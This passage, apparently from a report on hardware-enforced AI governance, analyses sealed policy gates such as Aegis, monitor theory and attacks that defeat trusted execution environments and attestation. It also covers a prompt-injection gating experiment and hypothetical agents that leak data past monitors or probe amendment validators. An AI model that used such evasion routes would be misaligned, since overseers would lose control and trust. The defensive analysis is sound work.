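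O'Gara and colleagues say engineers would first have to work out whether existing start-up checks can resist an attacker who owns the machine, how to verify licences on hundreds of thousands of chips, and which measure of work an attacker would find hardest to falsify. They would also have to decide how much work each licence should allow, since smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals. Most research on tamper protection concerns smartcards and other low-power devices, and nobody has tested the methods extensively on chips that draw hundreds of watts. Such tests may require help from the companies that design AI chips. If that help is unavailable, O'Gara and colleagues suggest starting with reprogrammable chips. Engineers could then attack the logic of a lock, but they would learn less about how its enclosure copes with the heat of a real AI processor.

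## Sealed ethics rules: correct enforcement of a wrong specification

A perfect enclosure would protect a policy unit's rules from tampering, whether the rules were good or bad. To prevent harm, the unit also needs correct rules and enough information to apply them, which sealing does not provide.

If the designers of the infusion pump in the first section meant to cap a drug at 5 milligrams an hour but typed 50, the sealed unit would allow ten times the intended dose, and a hospital engineer who noticed the mistake couldn't correct it. If the cap were right but a faulty sensor reported half the true flow, the unit would allow 10 milligrams an hour while every reading looked normal. Neither case involves an attacker, and every cryptographic check would succeed.

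In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) modelled a robot's ethical decision procedure and tested it with model checking, a systematic search through the states a model can reach. They confirmed that the procedure chooses actions that keep people safe when it can, but noted that their method assumes someone else has already decided the ethical priorities.

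### How Aegis works

Mazzocchetti (2026), in *Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems*, describes a system named Aegis that tries to make ethical rules a condition of running at all. It governs AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email or databases. It works in five steps:

1. **Binding.** A founding authority signs the text of the rules. At first start, the system ties together the machine's hardware identity, the signed rules and the authority's public key. If this record does not verify, nothing runs.
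2. **Checking.** The agent proposes an action, such as a message or a command to another program. A checking program compares it with the rules and estimates how uncertain that judgement is. A gate in the core of the operating system, which is supposed to be the only way out, releases the action if it complies and the uncertainty is below a set limit.
3. **Recording.** The system produces a zero-knowledge proof for each action, which lets an outsider confirm the result of a computation without seeing the data behind it. It stores the proof in a log where each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that later changes show.
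4. **Shutdown.** The checking program also compares the fingerprint of the rules with the original. If they differ, the gate locks and the system issues a signed shutdown certificate. No administrator can override this.
5. **Amendment.** Five validators, which are also programs, review any proposed change to the rules. If three approve, the authority signs the new version and the machine repeats the binding step.

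At most, a proof in the log shows that the checking program ran correctly on the rules and data it received. Mazzocchetti's claim that the proofs show the machine "could not have acted unethically even if it wanted to" is therefore too strong. In the pump examples, a proof would be just as valid if the cap were 50 milligrams or the sensor were faulty.

### What the Aegis tests show

In the tampering test, Mazzocchetti changed the stored fingerprint of the rules while the system was running. The check took a median of 238 milliseconds over 100 trials. In five runs comparing an agent under Aegis with an ungoverned one on matched tasks, the checks added about 9.4 milliseconds to each action.

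| Result | With Aegis | Without Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes within the policy | 98.2% | 65.7% |
| Episodes in which the gate blocked an action | 12.3% | 0% |
| Episodes needed to recover from a disturbance | 2.3 | 7.1 |

The tampering test used the one attack that the system is built to detect. Comparing fingerprints reveals practically any change to a file, so the test mainly confirms that the parts are connected properly and respond quickly. A real attacker would be more likely to alter the checking program, give it false data or bypass the gate.

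The 98.2% figure measures compliance with Aegis's own policy, so an agent that perfectly obeyed a harmful policy would score 100%. The remaining 1.8% needs explaining, because Aegis's gate is supposed to make violations impossible. Mazzocchetti doesn't say whether the gate let some forbidden actions through or the scoring used a different reading of the rules than the gate did.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate either. The agent under Aegis did 32.5 percentage points better than the ungoverned one, but the gate intervened in only 12.3% of episodes, so at least 20 points of the improvement must have another cause. Earlier blocks may have changed the agent's later behaviour, or the agent may have been better even without the gate. The ungoverned one was a basic language-model agent with no memory between steps, so the two differed in more than the gate.

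The published procedure also seems stricter than the one he tested. It locks the whole machine whenever an action fails the check. If one episode in eight contained such an action, the machine would typically halt within its first ten episodes. In the test description, the gate can block or postpone an action without shutting down the machine, which is more practical. But he does not say how many of the blocked actions were harmless, so the rate of wrongful stops cannot be calculated from the results.

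Mazzocchetti founded the company that developed Aegis and owns the intellectual property. He has not released the full code, and he lists independent tests and hardware-rooted attestation as future work. For now, Aegis is a software system with a planned hardware seal. *KYA* (2026), a later proposal for controlling agents, cites the 238-millisecond figure only as a claim. The Aegis results make it plausible that a gate can check an agent's actions without much delay, but they are weak evidence that it would resist an attacker and no evidence that its rules are good.

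### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Even flawless hardware cannot enforce some rules by blocking actions. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) identified which rules a monitor cannot enforce if it works by tracking a program's steps and stopping it before a forbidden one. Such a monitor can base its decision on what the program has done and is about to do, but not on what it will do later or might have done in other circumstances.

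It follows that the monitor must be able to judge each run of the program separately, and that the rule must meet two further conditions:

- If a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it. In symbols, if a finite run τ breaks the rule, so does τ followed by any continuation σ.
- Every violation appears after a finite number of steps. If a run σ breaks the rule, then for some number *i* its first *i* steps already break it.

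Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. If the program has, the monitor stops it at its next attempt to send.

A monitor that only blocks actions can prevent an overdose but can't ensure treatment. If the rule is that every patient who needs a dose must eventually receive one, the monitor can never detect a violation, because the pump might still deliver the dose however long the patient has waited. A ten-minute deadline would make a violation detectable, but stopping the pump wouldn't prevent it, because the deadline would still pass without a dose.

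A unit with more control can enforce some of these duties. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every payment must be followed by a confirmation. A system that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce this rule, but a gate that must allow or refuse the payment at once can't, because a sent payment can't be recalled. Holding an action back is useful only if the delay does no harm, and in medicine it often does.

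Even a rule of the right kind depends on how it defines the action it forbids. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that the designer must find them all. An AI agent forbidden to send email could put the same information in a shared document or in the address of a web page it requests. The monitor would correctly enforce its definition of sending, but the information would still get out.

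Schneider's result still allows designers who can't enforce the exact rule to enforce a stricter one that implies it, such as cutting the agent off from every network once it has read a file. The monitor will then block harmless actions too. In the extreme case it blocks everything, which satisfies any prohibition but makes the machine useless.

### What no general checker can decide

A unit might instead try to examine a whole program before letting an agent run it, but Rice's theorem limits what it can determine. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. An example is recommending a lethal dose for at least one patient. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has such a property.

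Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply the theorem to AI agents. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program *p* on an input *x* and, if *p* finishes, runs a dangerous program *q*. The agent is dangerous on *x* exactly when *p* finishes on *x*. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent is dangerous could also tell whether any program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. They also show that for any algorithm that labels every agent safe or unsafe, someone could build an agent that looks up its own label and does the opposite.

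These proofs assume unlimited memory and time. With finite limits, an algorithm can answer the question, but Franco and Gershenson show that the problem is PSPACE-complete. Every known general method for solving PSPACE-complete problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so finding the answer may still take too long in practice.

Under the theorem, no checker can always be right, but a cautious one could still refuse every program that it can't prove safe. For example, a hospital could approve 20 programs that its engineers have verified and block all others, even harmless ones. A unit wired to a pump can also avoid the problem by checking each command to the motor, without predicting what the program will do next.

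Rules about meaning are harder to check than rules about numbers. Ray considers an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules: it must not send personal information to unapproved recipients, pay anyone more than a set amount a day, or send anything after the user withdraws permission. A simple program can check exactly whether a payment is within the limit and whether the user has withdrawn permission. To recognise personal information, the gate needs a judge, typically another AI model, which will sometimes be wrong.

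Ray ran an agent through 949 episodes in which outsiders had planted instructions in the material it read. Without a gate, the agent carried out the planted instructions in 45 episodes. With a strict AI judge at the gate, it did so in only 4, but the gate blocked 78% of its tool calls, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient judge blocked only 12% of calls, but the agent still carried out the planted instructions in 30 episodes, a reduction that could be due to chance.

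In a separate test of 23 judges, Ray used a statistical procedure to set each judge's threshold so that it should miss at most 5% of violations. For every judge, the resulting threshold blocked everything. This happened because he set each threshold using only about half of his 35 examples of violations, and the procedure needed at least 19. With *n* examples, it can't certify a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1), even for a judge that makes no mistakes. The result is therefore little evidence about the quality of the judges, but it shows that a designer who wants a guarantee needs many examples of forbidden actions, which may be hard to find for rare disasters.

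### Harm made of permitted actions

Actions that the rules permit individually can cause harm in combination. Suppose one pump delivers an opioid and another a sedative. Both drugs slow a patient's breathing, and a combined dose above 10 units is dangerous, where a unit of either drug slows breathing by the same amount. Each pump has a sealed cap of 6 units, which is safe for either drug alone. If both pumps run at their caps, the patient receives 12 units and may stop breathing, even though both pumps have worked correctly.

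Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version in which one agent has capability *u*₁, another has *u*₂, and neither can reach a forbidden result *f* alone, but the two capabilities together produce it. Spera concedes that the mathematics is simple and that security researchers have long known of similar cases. He sampled 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one prerequisite. This suggests that such combinations are common in ordinary work, but it doesn't show how often they are harmful. He works for a company and describes his methods as covered by a provisional patent, so he has an interest in the problem seeming important.

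Schneider's theory and Spera's are both right, though they may seem to contradict each other. Schneider's implies that several monitors working together enforce all their rules at once, and the two pumps do enforce both caps. But neither cap limits the pumps' combined total.

A designer could add a unit that measures both pumps and caps the total at 10, but it would need a trustworthy connection to each pump. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that applies this approach to AI agents on a shared computer cluster, checking each agent's actions against its authorised job and looking for patterns across agents. (The system is also named AEGIS but is separate from Mazzocchetti's.) Alternatively, the designer could lower each cap to 5. The total could then never exceed 10, even with no connection between the pumps, but a patient who needed 6 units of the opioid and no sedative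 couldn't have them.

Checks on the same action can also interfere with one another if one of them corrects the action instead of just blocking it. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend up to $1,000 and orders 100 items at a recorded price of $8. The spending check approves the $800 order. A data check then corrects the outdated price to $12, so the agent places a $1,200 order.

In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) studied this problem with software checks on authority, budget and data quality. The remedy is to repeat every check after a correction, but when two checks can both make corrections, their order can matter. Besanson tried both orders on 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets, and the results differed in 86. Designers therefore have to specify the order as part of the rules before they seal the unit.

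### Three robots and one line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, showed how little may separate a helpful rule from a harmful one. They used two humanoid robots in a guessing game with two buttons. One robot stood in for a human player who didn't know which button was correct, and the other was its assistant, which did know.

About once a second, the assistant considered five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. It predicted where both robots would end up under each option, then scored each outcome with the formula

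*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

where *d* is a robot's final distance in metres from the wrong button. A robot that ends on the wrong button scores 0.08, and one that ends a metre away scores more than 0.99. In the ethical version, the assistant chose the option with the highest score for the human. If the human walked toward the wrong button, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the right one.

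Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that selected the score. When the assistant used its own score instead of the human's, it went to the correct button and ignored the human. When it used the human's score with a minus sign in front, it pointed to the wrong button whenever the human was heading for the right one, using the same prediction system that had made it helpful.

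This is good evidence that the same machinery can serve opposite purposes, at least in a robot whose values occupy one line of code. It is weaker evidence about AI systems whose behaviour comes from training, because no single line holds their values. The experiment also didn't test perception, since an overhead camera system supplied the location of everything. The experimenters gave the assistant the correct answer, and the "human" always followed its advice.

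A seal would have prevented anyone from changing the line after manufacture, even to correct a minus sign that an engineer had put there by mistake. Vanderelst and Winfield considered a different safeguard, in which the robot would check its ethical rules with a secure server and stop working if the check failed. They thought it feasible but unlikely to deter a determined hacker or an unethical designer. A designer who controls both the robot and the server can make any rules pass the check.

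Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, treat this kind of corruption as one of several dangers of giving machines the capacity for ethical reasoning. They point out that even a perfect reasoner reaches false conclusions from false premises, for example if it fails to detect that people are present. They also worry about scale, because a doctor with slightly bad judgement affects only his own patients, while a manufacturer can install the same error in a million machines. If each machine made ten decisions a day and the error affected one in 100,000, the machines would make 100 wrong decisions every day.

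Some ethical questions may have no correct answer to install. Many philosophers hold that values such as honesty and kindness can conflict with no common scale for weighing them. Actions would then be only partially ordered, meaning that for some pairs neither action is better. The machine must still act, so its designers have to pick a rule. Cave and colleagues fear that one group's choice, perhaps made without much thought, could spread to every society that uses the machine. Sealing the rules would make it harder for those societies to object.

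People may also lose the ability to correct the machine. Cave and colleagues note that automation erodes skills and then tends to fail in unusual situations, when people need those skills most. A policy unit that shuts down in a difficult case would return the decision to staff who had stopped making such decisions. This forecast is based on experience with other automation, such as autopilots, and Cave and colleagues do not test it on ethical judgement.

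### Who may change the rules

A mistake in a rule that nobody can change is permanent, and even a correct rule can go out of date. For example, a cap of 10 millilitres an hour allows twice as much of a drug if the manufacturer doubles its concentration.

Signed updates would solve both problems, but anyone who stole the signing key could raise the cap on every pump at once, and the seal would prevent the hospitals from lowering it.

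Aegis faces the same dilemma. Mazzocchetti lists the policy layer among the parts that nobody can change after first start, but elsewhere he lets three of the five validators approve amendments. In practice, "immutable" means that nobody can change the rules alone or in secret. That protection is useful but weaker than true immutability. The validators judge requests by criteria that people wrote in advance, so an error in those criteria could mislead all five. The AI agent can itself request changes to how it weighs its ethical rules, and by submitting many requests it might learn which justifications the validators accept. Mazzocchetti acknowledges that validators might collude or that an institution might capture them.

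Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the enclosures described in the previous section, would leave such changes to overseers named in advance. That brings back human judgement, and the overseers could be bribed or coerced.

Designers can soften the dilemma, for example by making a pump accept only updates that lower its cap. The maker could then correct 50 to 5, and a thief could not raise it again. But the thief could lower the cap to zero and stop every patient's treatment, and nobody could fix a cap that was too low to begin with. A compulsory 30-day delay before updates take effect would give hospitals time to notice a forged update, but it would also delay genuine corrections.

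The choice between a permanent rule and one that a keyholder can change depends on whether the rule is more likely to be wrong or the key is more likely to fall into the wrong hands. Engineers can test a dose limit for a single drug so thoroughly that permanence may be the smaller risk. A broad ethical code will almost certainly need revision, so its safety will depend on whoever is allowed to revise it.

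### The case for narrow rules

Defenders of sealed policy units can accept most of these objections and answer that the units should enforce less. Many serious harms depend on something easy to measure, such as a dose, a speed or a sum of money. A unit can cap these without a theory of ethics, and people can debate the limits before anyone seals them.

Caps and bans are safety properties, so a monitor can enforce them exactly if its measurements are right. Ray shows that an algorithm can also check in advance whether a set of such rules will ever block anything, which helps designers find rules that have no effect. This is possible for spending limits, quotas and the withdrawal of permission, where the counters only go up. No algorithm can do it for every set of rules if the rule language allows two counters that can go down as well as up and can be tested for zero, so designers have a practical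 reason to keep the language simple.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) reviews several existing systems of this kind. When an AI agent tries to use a tool, Progent checks the tool's name and arguments against fixed rules. AgentSpec applies structured rules to agents that write code, control robots or drive cars. FORGE can account for earlier events and apply its rules across several agents, which could help prevent harms such as the combined doses above. These systems show that narrow rules are practical in software, but none of them determines what the rules should be.

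Narrow rules still leave gaps. An assistant that may pay each recipient at most $1,000 a day can still spend $50,000 in a day by paying 50 recipients. A limit on the daily total would close that gap, but only if the designer thought to add it. Defenders of narrow rules can reply that an electrical fuse also prevents only one kind of accident and is still worth installing. That is reasonable as long as nobody advertises the rules as protection against every kind of harm.

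Even a simple spending cap depends on hardware that its owner can't manipulate. A daily limit needs a trustworthy clock, because anyone who can move the date forward can get a new allowance whenever the old one runs out.

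## Laboratory attacks on hardware roots of trust

Chip 4711's licence counter needs the same kind of hardware. Security researchers buy such hardware and attack it to test how well it resists its owner. A successful attack proves that someone with a stated budget and access can defeat a protection on a named model. It is stronger evidence than a designer's list of expected attacks because other laboratories can repeat it, but it doesn't measure how often attackers succeed elsewhere.

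The access an attack requires matters as much as its cost. Some attacks need only control of the machine's software, while others need a few minutes with the case open or a laser aimed at the bare chip. A cloud customer can reasonably worry less about physical attacks, but a kill-switch designer can't, because the machine's owner has every kind of access.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls and data but leave the government a way to decrypt them. Like a kill-switch, it was meant to protect an outsider's interest against the person who held the device.

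Each conversation had its own 80-bit session key. The sending chip encrypted a copy of that key with a second key unique to the chip and placed the result in a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's unique key. With authorisation, police could combine the halves, recover the session key and decrypt the call. To make users send the field, the designers built the receiving chip to decrypt nothing until it received a valid one.

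But the receiving chip didn't know the sender's unique key, so it couldn't tell whether the field contained the right session key. It could check only a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated partly from the rest of the field. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, pointed out that a random field would pass this check about once in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 attempts, so a sender could use his own chip to test random fields until one passed. The receiver would decrypt the message as usual, but police who opened the field would find random bits.

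Blaze worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and the National Security Agency, which designed the cipher, had supplied him with a prototype card. Each attempt took about 38 milliseconds, so a forgery took 42 minutes on average. Sixty cards working in parallel would need less than 45 seconds. With one card, the delay was too long for a phone call but tolerable for email or stored files, and Blaze built a file-encryption program that used the forgery. He did not break the cipher or open the chip. He cautioned that the timings came from a prototype and that the agency planned to discourage the attack in later versions.

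A longer checksum was the best remedy. At the same speed, one card would take about five years on average to forge a 32-bit checksum and about 22 billion years to forge a 64-bit one. But the field containing the checksum had no spare room, and enlarging it meant redesigning much of the system. Slowing each check to two seconds would have delayed every honest call and made forgery take only about 50 times longer. Making the chip destroy itself after too many invalid fields would prevent forgery, but anybody who could inject noise into the line could then disable the chip.

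The government's standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that its researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a user could nullify the field with substantial time and trouble. This defence is fair if every user has to take that trouble, but Blaze expected that one expert could write a software patch that people with little skill could then install.

The forgery was only one reason Clipper failed. Blaze (2011) judged in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the plan would probably have collapsed even with a stronger mechanism. It required expensive hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free, and the government's key database would have been an attractive target.

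### TEE.fail

Researchers today mostly attack trusted execution environments. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this hardware separates the company running a chip from the company securing it and from the customer who controls the data. Intel's SGX protects parts of programs, and its TDX protects whole virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. All three encrypt data before it leaves the processor for the memory modules, and can produce attestations.

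In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked the connection between the processor and its memory. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the two and lets an observer record the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts and assembled them with tweezers and simple soldering irons. They also controlled the machine's operating system, as any owner would.

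The traffic was encrypted, but the encryption was deterministic. If *k* is the processor's secret memory key, it stores data *m* at address *a* as

*c* = E(*k*, *a*, *m*)

This encryption doesn't vary with time, so the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted value. An observer who can't decrypt a value can still recognise it when it reappears. When a computer signs a message, it repeatedly looks up entries in a small table, in an order that depends on the signing key. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation by recognising the encrypted table entries.

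Encrypting with a counter that changed on every write would have hidden the repetitions. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, while the server version supports a terabyte. An 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block, for example, would take up 125 gigabytes per terabyte, and the processor would have to protect the counters too.

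The key came from a machine with the status "UpToDate", meaning it had all of Intel's security updates. With the key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports for programs that ran with no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. It also says that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at the highest level of trust.

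Chuang and colleagues then used the forgery against Nvidia's protection for AI workloads, which relies on an Intel or AMD processor to attest to the rest of the machine. They did not have to break the Nvidia chip, because they could forge the Intel evidence and present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection.

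Researchers extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's recent Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from malicious software, but it doesn't hide the electrical signals travelling to the memory modules.

### One key and many machines

A remote checker sees only an attestation report and its signature. If the checker accepts any genuine, updated Intel processor, an attacker with one extracted key can make any number of unprotected computers look genuine. Suppose a network contains 900 honest machines and an attacker adds 100 false ones. Each valid report then has a 10% chance of coming from a false machine as far as the checker can tell, so even reports from honest machines become less trustworthy. The checker can limit the damage by recording which processor signed each report, since 100 machines using the same processor's identity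 would look suspicious.

When machines share a key, an attack on one can expose data from all of them. Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of about $57 million, kept one master key in the protected memory of all its validators. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one node and used it to obtain the master key, which let them read confidential data across the whole network.

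A licensing authority would be in a better position because it keeps a list of chips. Someone who steals the device key from one chip can impersonate only that chip, and the authority can revoke the key once it learns of the theft. Until then, if the owner has also replaced the chip's firmware, the chip can keep reporting that it runs the approved version.

Intel can't repair the weakness in processors it has already sold. Manufacturers often fix sold processors by updating their microcode, a layer of low-level instructions, but the memory encryption is a fixed circuit. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could change it. The researchers suggest accepting attestations only from processors known to be in secure places, which several blockchain projects have begun to do.

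### Attacks that change memory

WireTap and Battering RAM became public a few weeks before TEE.fail. Both worked on DDR4, an older type of memory than the DDR5 in current servers. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the interposers at $50 to $1,000. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only recorded traffic, and TEE.fail extended the same approach to DDR5.

Battering RAM also altered what the processor read. According to The Hacker News (2025), the interposer behaved normally while the machine started and passed all trust checks. When someone flipped a switch, it redirected protected addresses to locations the attacker controlled. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, described the result as a fundamental vulnerability in cloud hardware. A licensing authority that inspected a machine's memory only at start-up would miss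 this attack.

DDR5 blocks the redirection attack, but researchers have since found another. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an interposer that discards selected writes to memory. The old value stays there, still correctly encrypted, so the processor reads it as if it were new.

| Attack | Reported | Memory | Cost of interposer | What it does to memory traffic |
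|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records it |
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | DDR4 | $50 | Redirects it |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records it |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Under $200 | Discards some writes |

DDRop altered protected memory on an up-to-date Intel TDX machine. The attack overwrote the measurement that a virtual machine uses to prove it started in a trusted state, so a machine under the attacker's control could pass as a trusted one. It also read a victim's memory and switched a victim into debug mode, though the paper demonstrates these two results only in TDX's default setting.

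The missing protection is called freshness, the guarantee that a value is the latest one written. If chip 4711 kept its seven-day licence counter in memory without freshness, an owner could keep the licence from ever running out by discarding every update to the counter. A designer can avoid the problem by keeping the counter inside the processor, as Petrie's security blocks do.

### When the signature check is wrong

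Some attacks exploit a mistake in the check instead of attacking the memory. Signature schemes usually sign a short fingerprint of a message, h(*m*), instead of the whole message. This is safe only if nobody can find a different message *m*′ with the same fingerprint, because a signature made for *m* would also verify for *m*′.

AMD's processors check a signature before they accept new microcode. In February 2025 Google disclosed that this check used an insecure hash function, which let attackers load malicious microcode on machines protected by SEV-SNP (Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists the flaw as CVE-2024-56161). Attackers did not need to steal AMD's signing key, so guarding it better would not have helped. A licence check with the same mistake could accept a licence that the authority never signed.

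Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found a deeper failure in EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. AMD had designed these chips so that old firmware could not pass for new. Each chip holds a secret number *s*, the root seed, and derives a different attestation secret for each firmware version by applying a one-way function H repeatedly. In simplified form, version *v* receives

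K(*v*) = H applied 255 − *v* times to *s*

The firmware for version 10 can compute the secret for version 9 by applying H once more, but not the secret for version 11, because nobody knows a practical way to reverse H. So an attacker who controls version 10 shouldn't be able to pass the chip off as running version 11.

Anyone who has *s* can compute all the secrets, and Shen and Qin obtained it using only software. They exploited a flaw in the permanent start-up code to run their own program on AMD's security processor and reached the fuses that hold *s*, which AMD had protected against reading but not properly against writing. They could then forge a report for any firmware version, including one that fixed the flaw they had used. Such forgery matters for Petrie's plan to license chips through firmware, because a regulator would want each chip to attest that it had installed the latest update.

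The Fabricked attack on AMD processors shows how a lock can fail while it is being set up. Before AMD's SEV-SNP protection starts, motherboard firmware configures how data travel inside the processor. AMD's security model treats that firmware as untrusted, but AMD relied on it to lock the configuration afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how researchers at ETH Zurich skipped that step. They also made the security processor's writes disappear, so that processor reported that the protection was working when it had never been set up. The researchers claimed a 100% success rate, and AMD published firmware updates.

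Five months after Fabricked became public, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack through the same internal connections. The attack redirects the security processor's reads and writes to an attacker-controlled device and can also forge valid attestations. AMD can distribute a firmware update much faster than it can replace a chip, but an update that blocks one route of attack may leave others open.

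### Fault injection

The voltage attack that Petrie and Aarne described can work even if the chip's design is correct. It is a form of fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a circuit until it computes a wrong result. A transistor needs enough voltage and time to switch. If the voltage dips or the clock ticks too early, the chip may keep an old value or skip an instruction. A signature check is an attractive target because its long calculation ends in a single yes or no, and the attacker has to corrupt only that answer. Shen and Qin cite earlier experiments in which researchers used precisely timed faults to load malicious firmware past the check on AMD's security processor.

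Most attempts fail, but an owner can restart the chip and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *f*, the average number of attempts is 1/*f*. If *f* is one in a thousand and the attacker makes one attempt a second, the average attack takes about 17 minutes. If the chip repeats the check and the attacker has to corrupt both results independently, the average rises to 1/*f*² = 1 million attempts, or about 12 days. With three such checks, it rises to about 32 years.

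These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the checks failing independently. One long disturbance could corrupt all three at once. Designers can make this less likely by putting random delays between the checks, so that the attacker doesn't know when each one will run.

Software can also inject faults. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells so often that electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring cells, including ones the program has no permission to touch. University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack that used such errors on an Nvidia GPU to take control of the whole host computer. It worked even when the standard hardware barrier between a computer's devices and its main memory was switched on.

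Nvidia had recommended error-correcting memory as the defence against Rowhammer, but Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, reports that a newer attack, GPUThor, casts doubt on that advice for Nvidia's workstation cards. Whether such attacks threaten a licence check depends on where the check stores its data. A separate circuit with its own storage would be much harder to reach this way than firmware that uses the GPU's ordinary memory.

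### Protections on AI chips

Nvidia's data-centre chips already have several parts that a licence check would need. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) examined the H100's protections in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The chip checks Nvidia's signature on important firmware before running it. Its identity key is burned into the silicon during manufacture, and apparently only one security processor on the chip can read it.

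Most of the system is secret, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of it by intercepting communications between the chip and its software and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. They could not determine which of two processors performed some security tasks. Secrecy may slow attackers, but it also makes it hard for a foreign buyer to confirm that a chip contains no hidden off-switch.

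The GPU's protections also depend on the protected virtual machine that configures it, which runs on the Intel or AMD processor. Anyone who compromises that virtual machine also undermines the GPU's security. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, customers can use several linked GPUs in protected mode. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer can verify each GPU's mode but can't yet get attested evidence about the software that manages the links or the routes it has set. An authority that wanted to limit the size of a training run would need this information because it shows which chips are working together.

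The MOLE attack exploited the lack of a proper firmware check in Arm's Mali GPUs. An attacker who controlled the driver software loaded malicious firmware that could copy data from protected memory or silently change an AI system's answers. *FAARM* (2025) proposes a signature check to prevent this. Nvidia's H100 already has such checks, so MOLE isn't evidence that Nvidia's design is vulnerable.

None of these protections guarantees that a machine will keep running. Gu and colleagues note that whoever controls the host computer can interrupt its work at will. An intruder who wants to stop the machine wrongfully may therefore not need to touch a kill-switch.

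### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD don't dispute the TEE.fail results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of what its product was designed to prevent. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for the same reason. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said it had stated since 2021 that its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data.

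Critics reply that customers buy this technology because they don't trust the company that has the machine. Moore, a security specialist with more than three decades of experience, said physical access was "the entire point" in an article reproduced by Wombatech (2025). According to the article, more than a dozen organisations gave customers confusing, misleading or false assurances about their protection.

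For an ordinary cloud service, the manufacturers have a reasonable case. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google data centres with armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical security. A stranger carrying an interposer would have to get past all of this, and an employee who helped would risk discovery. The cloud company also has a strong commercial reason not to steal from its customers. The essay concludes that these precautions are the only remaining barrier to a cheap and fast attack. Its writer works for Ritual, whose product depends on trusted execution environments, and so had little to gain from exaggerating their weakness.

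A kill-switch has to work even when the people guarding the chip work for the adversary. A manufacturer may exclude a smuggler who holds the chip from its security model, but an export-control authority can't, because smugglers are the reason for having the switch. A product could therefore meet its manufacturer's specification and still be useless as a kill-switch.

Accepting only machines in secure places is the usual remedy, but it helps less here. Intel has proposed a system in which a data centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. An authority could refuse licences to chips that no trusted operator vouches for, which might catch a smuggled chip when its licence came up for renewal. This wouldn't stop a chip whose owner had already removed the licence check, and an adversarial operator could sign a false statement.

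### From one machine to 10,000 chips

No AI-chip off-switch has been deployed, so the attacks on trusted execution environments did not test one. They mostly let an attacker falsify a machine's report about itself. A false report could help an owner get licences or conceal a firmware change, but it wouldn't necessarily disable a separate circuit that halts the chip. Petrie's main design also stores no secret that an interposer could reveal.

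The interposers may not work on the AI chips either. They fit between a server's processor and its removable memory modules, but an H100's memory is inside the same package as the chip. Gu and colleagues think opening the package and probing those connections would be technically difficult and would probably ruin the chip. Nvidia treats such attacks as out of scope, so the chip's protection depends more on the difficulty of the attack than on any promise from Nvidia.

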